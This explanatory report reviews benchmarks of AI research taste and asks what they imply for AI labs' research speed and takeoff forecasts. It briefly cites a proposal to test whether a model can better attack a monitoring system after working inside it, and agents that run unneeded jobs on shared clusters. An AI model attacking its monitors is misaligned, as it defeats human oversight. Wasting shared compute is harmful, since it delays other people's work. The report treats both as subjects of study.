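The standard way to check a prediction about a single run is to run the experiment and compare its score with the prediction. Doing this for a whole research project is rarely affordable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) started from proposals for four months of work by one or two researchers, with up to $15,000 of compute a month. Its benchmark covers 50 generated proposals. If those are of similar size, carrying them all out could take $3 million of compute and at least 200 months of researchers' time.

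Tests of project choice therefore use substitutes. TASTE uses expert preferences, while TastyBench and IdeaTaste use what researchers went on to cite or publish. A model can do poorly by any of these standards for reasons other than bad judgment.

### What experts prefer

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 prompts. One proposal was to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more effectively after working inside it. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

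Before discussion, two expert researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only the benchmark's 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's choice is the pair's label. The estimate of 77% human agreement comes from comparing these labels with scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. For 50 of the pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

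Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, more than any other model tested. The others scored as low as about 41%, and chance could explain all of their results. Fable 5 was only narrowly above the 50% expected by chance, given a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Its agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Some of Fable 5's errors come from judging proposals by how well they answered their prompts. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on this, but the models often did. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If the overall 60% comes from the same setup, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt, which is worse than random guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompts, the models' agreement on these 18 pairs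 rose by 17 percentage points. This part of the gap has more to do with following the instructions than with judging research.

### What a low score means when experts disagree

If experts often contradict one another, even a perfect judge will disagree with many of the labels. If every pair has a right answer, all experts are equally good at finding it, and their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement implies how often each one is right and the highest score a perfect judge could expect.

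| How often two experts agree | How often each expert is right | A perfect judge's score | True accuracy of a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (all pairs, before discussion) | 62% | 62% | 91% |
| 68% (confident, after discussion) | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 77% (the final benchmark) | 87% | 87% | 64% |

Filtering the preferences makes a low score more informative. An almost perfect judge could score 60% on the unfiltered preferences because the labels are so unreliable. The same score on the final benchmark suggests that Fable 5 is right about 64% of the time, well behind the experts. But the filtering also limits the test to pairs where someone saw a clear difference, so the result provides little evidence about how well Fable 5 would do on close decisions.

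The calculation assumes there is a right answer, but sometimes there may not be one. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work. More care would fix these mistakes. In another 23%, they disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could settle. But in 21% of cases they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can show which of them was right.

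When a model disagrees with an expert for that last reason, its lower score reflects different priorities. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that accounts for such differences by learning a separate model of each researcher's taste from their ratings of ideas. This would help an agent choose projects its user finds worthwhile, but the model would also learn that user's mistakes.

### What researchers cite and publish

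For TastyBench (2025), Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations, instead of asking experts to judge them. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a summary of each paper's core idea and asked them to reproduce the ranking. All three did poorly.

The researchers were cautious about what this meant. They had no human scores for comparison, and a short summary may leave out the details that made a paper useful. Citations also depend on things besides the choice of project, such as who wrote the paper and how fashionable the topic was. The models tested are now more than a year old.

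In *IdeaTaste*, each of the six models wrote proposals in batches of 300 for four areas of AI research. A judge model then checked whether a proposal shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan with a 2026 paper. The human level comes from comparing the 2026 papers with one another in the same way.

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The table compares the ideas in one area, machine-learning systems, when the models could read proposals from an earlier round. Each figure is the share of 2026 papers with at least one match.

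| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 12.1% | 23.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even human researchers rarely match one another on approach, so a mismatch is normal for good research. Each human paper also had more chances to match another paper than to match a proposal, because there were more than 5,000 other papers but only 300 proposals. But matching rose slowly as a model wrote more proposals, and it levelled off well below the human level even when there were as many proposals as papers.

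A proposal can be reasonable even if it doesn't match the paper it is compared with. Some language models consist of many "experts", only a few of which are used for each piece of text, and moving them in and out of memory takes time. A 2026 paper proposed training the model to reuse recently active experts. One AI proposal described the same idea and counted as a match. Another suggested predicting which experts would be needed and loading them early. This is a reasonable way to address the same problem, but it did not match on approach.

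Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers, without being told which were which, to help check whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Unmatched and matched proposals received nearly the same overall scores, 37.9 and 39.2 out of 100. The gap was larger for expected chance of success, where unmatched proposals scored 46.6 and matched ones 54.2.

How often a model matched human ideas was a poor guide to the quality of its ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers. A low score on *IdeaTaste* therefore shows that a model's ideas differ from researchers' ideas, but is weak evidence that they are worse. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to Opus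 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The ratings differed most on expected success, where proposals averaged 50.4 and papers 70.7. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. The papers had also been selected for success, since researchers usually publish ideas that worked, while nobody had tried the proposals.

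## Do the results carry over to research inside AI companies?

Most tests of how agents choose experiments use one GPU or a few, and agents usually see a score within hours. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do research on far larger clusters, which many projects share. Researchers there often run small experiments to decide what goes into a much larger training run.

### Small runs that stand for large ones

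In Jaffe and Sherburn's task, participants choose data for a model with about 33.5 million parameters and are scored on that model's loss. A company would want to know whether the choice also helps a model thousands of times larger, because the ranking of ideas can change with scale.

Suppose one idea lowers a small model's loss by 4%, but the benefit halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Another idea lowers the loss by 1% at every scale. After a run with ten times the compute, the first idea still looks twice as good. At 1,000 times the compute, it lowers the loss by only 0.5%. To pick the second idea, an agent has to run both at several sizes and compare the trends, so agents that go by their latest score should do worse. There is little direct evidence on this. Five-minute pilots ranked candidates fairly well in *AI Research Preference Models*, but the full runs also fitted on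 a single GPU.

Large runs should also help agents because thinking costs little compared with the run itself. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, one day on 1,000 GPUs costs $60,000, while a whole TasteVal attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282. But longer thinking may not improve the design of such a run, since the gain from it in TasteVal was within the margin of error.

Unneeded work also does more harm on a shared cluster. In most tests, an agent gains nothing by leaving GPU time unused, but in a company another team can use that time. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs. On a cluster like this, an agent that finishes every listed job, as many did in ComputeWise, would delay other people's experiments.

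### Serial and parallel compute

A longer run lets an agent learn from more rounds of results, while a larger cluster only lets it run more experiments in each round, and the difference can be large.

Suppose an agent is looking for the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. Each run takes an hour on one GPU and shows whether its learning rate was too high. A single run in the middle of the range halves it. Three simultaneous runs, evenly spaced, cut it to a quarter. The table compares four ways to spend 12 GPU-hours:

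| GPUs | Rounds | Time | Part of the range still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 hours | 1/4,096 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 hours | 1/256 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 hours | 1/49 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 hour | 1/13 |

An agent would need 4,095 GPUs to match the first row in one hour. This is an extreme case, because every result determines where to look next. If the agent were screening twelve unrelated ideas once each, it would lose nothing by testing them all at the same time.

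TasteVal's 2.3x for Opus 5.5 applies to serial work. Companies have many GPUs and little time, and it's unclear whether agents' advantage would be larger or smaller in that setting. Agents can write dozens of proposals in minutes and watch many runs at once, which should help. But a batch is less useful when its experiments are similar, and Au and colleagues found that models often write nearly the same program again. An agent working serially can notice the repetition after one result, whereas in a batch it has already spent compute on all the copies. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel compute than serial compute, but they did not measure this.

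### Slow or unclear feedback

If each run takes six days, an agent can complete only eleven in a row in ten weeks, which should favour whoever makes better choices at the start. TasteVal can't show who that would be, because its participants completed more than 20 experiments per attempt.

Unclear feedback seems more likely to hurt agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule, models lost roughly half of their compute efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored their own ordinary tasks on METR's checklist of 16 features that make a task messy. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. They acknowledge that the features their tasks lack, such as real-time coordination with other agents, are among the most important in company research.

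### Who chooses the experiments at OpenAI?

OpenAI's September 2026 report has the most direct evidence. The company sorted the text its researchers' coding agents produced into Epoch AI's phases of research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

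Counting text probably understates how much agents decide. A decision to run one experiment before another takes a sentence, while the experiment's code can take thousands of lines. An agent that writes a hyperparameter sweep also picks many of the values. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so people very likely did not review every such choice.

Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure includes both small corrections and changes of direction, so it shows that agents needed help but not whether they needed help choosing experiments.

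OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which covers agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and a capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI concluded that humans are still central to AI development.

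These rates measure how often agents complete the tasks they are given. A researcher who assigns a task has already made the most important choice, and an agent can perfectly complete an experiment that isn't worth running. Checking training runs comes closest to choosing experiments because it can lead to stopping a run. But the agents in ComputeWise failed to recognise when a working run no longer mattered, which is harder than spotting a broken one.

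The number of experiments is just as ambiguous. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown considerably. More experiments could mean that researchers are testing more good ideas, or that agents have made it easy to run weak ones.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

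The public part of that estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

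An index like this measures the speed of progress. It would rise faster if researchers wrote code more quickly, ran more experiments or chose better ones, so it can't separate these causes. METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration doesn't separate them either. Stronger evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

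More compute for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has good reason to double its experimental compute too, so that it can test the extra ideas. Progress then doubles, with a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute. On this reasoning, less than half of the acceleration is due to AI, because the labour factor alone would speed up progress by 46%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experimental compute is a separate quantity.

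Tadepalli's result assumes that extra compute doesn't become much more expensive as a company uses more of it. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI's share to return to 80%.

In the same summary, one Anthropic researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks suggest that agents have so far helped more by making experiments easy to run than by choosing among them. As coding stops being the constraint, choosing the right ideas to run on the available GPUs becomes more valuable.

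METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's description of compute as a "gating factor", because a company that can buy GPUs or take them from other work may not hit a limit within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

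### Experiment selection in forecasts

Forecasters often treat research taste as a multiplier on compute, as if a lab with a better agent had more GPUs for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, applying Opus 5.5's 2.3x multiplier to all experimental compute would speed up software progress by about 45%, since 2.3^0.45 is 1.45. This assumes the company's researchers choose experiments only as well as the experts in TasteVal, and that an advantage in serial work carries over to a cluster.

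Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend more on how fast the multiplier grows. Better models choose better experiments, which produce better models sooner. The AI Futures Model, a simulation by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes this loop. In some of its runs, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's boost to research come faster than the one before, a result called a taste-only singularity.

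Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's assumption about taste with their own measurement. Under Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, taste doubles with roughly every 8 points on the ECI. In TasteVal, compute efficiency has doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. For a 20-point gain in general capability, that is the difference between a multiplier of about 6 and one of about 20. They ran 10,000 simulations:

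| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The median date moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend since December 2025 continues for years, and that taste improves as quickly in company research as on their single-GPU tasks. They also assume that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate.

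Even if all of that holds, the measurement is imprecise. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had assumed. TasteVal's data therefore favour a faster takeoff but don't rule out the original settings.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their rate to a model of when AI could keep algorithmic progress accelerating on its own, from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* by Cunningham and colleagues. For that to happen in the model, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15.4%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9%, but they left research taste for later work. TasteVal's rate makes experimental compute about 15.1% more effective per point, which would bring the total above the threshold for most of the values they consider plausible for the return to researcher quality,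 another parameter in the model.

The result depends on AI directing every experiment and on no research money going to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that plausible range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, so this forecast depends heavily on who chooses the experiments.

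### Clear metrics and open questions

The best argument that better selection can offset scarce compute is that much company research resembles TasteVal's tasks. Choosing a data mixture or improving a training recipe takes many GPU-hours and has a fairly clear measure of success. A company can apply a better model to that work without waiting for new chips. Jaffe and Sherburn's figures may also be too low. The researchers spent little effort getting the best out of each model, and companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments.

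The opposing argument is that a company's most important choices are which question to pursue and what would count as an answer. Agents have made these choices badly, as the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study show. Suppose half of the compute behind each advance goes into open questions, where agents choose no better than people. A 2.3x multiplier on the other, well-defined half would make research only 1.39 times as efficient overall. Even if agents needed no compute for the well-defined half, overall efficiency would only double.

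This limit would loosen if agents' judgment on open questions also improved. The versions of TasteVal without a scoring rule provide weak evidence that it might. On those versions, Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 5.0 lost similar proportions of their efficiency, so the newer model kept most of its lead, and there was no sign that progress is slower when the goal is unclear. But the test covered only two models and four tasks, and the results are very uncertain. Opus 5.0 could have kept anywhere from 19% to 104% of its ordinary efficiency.
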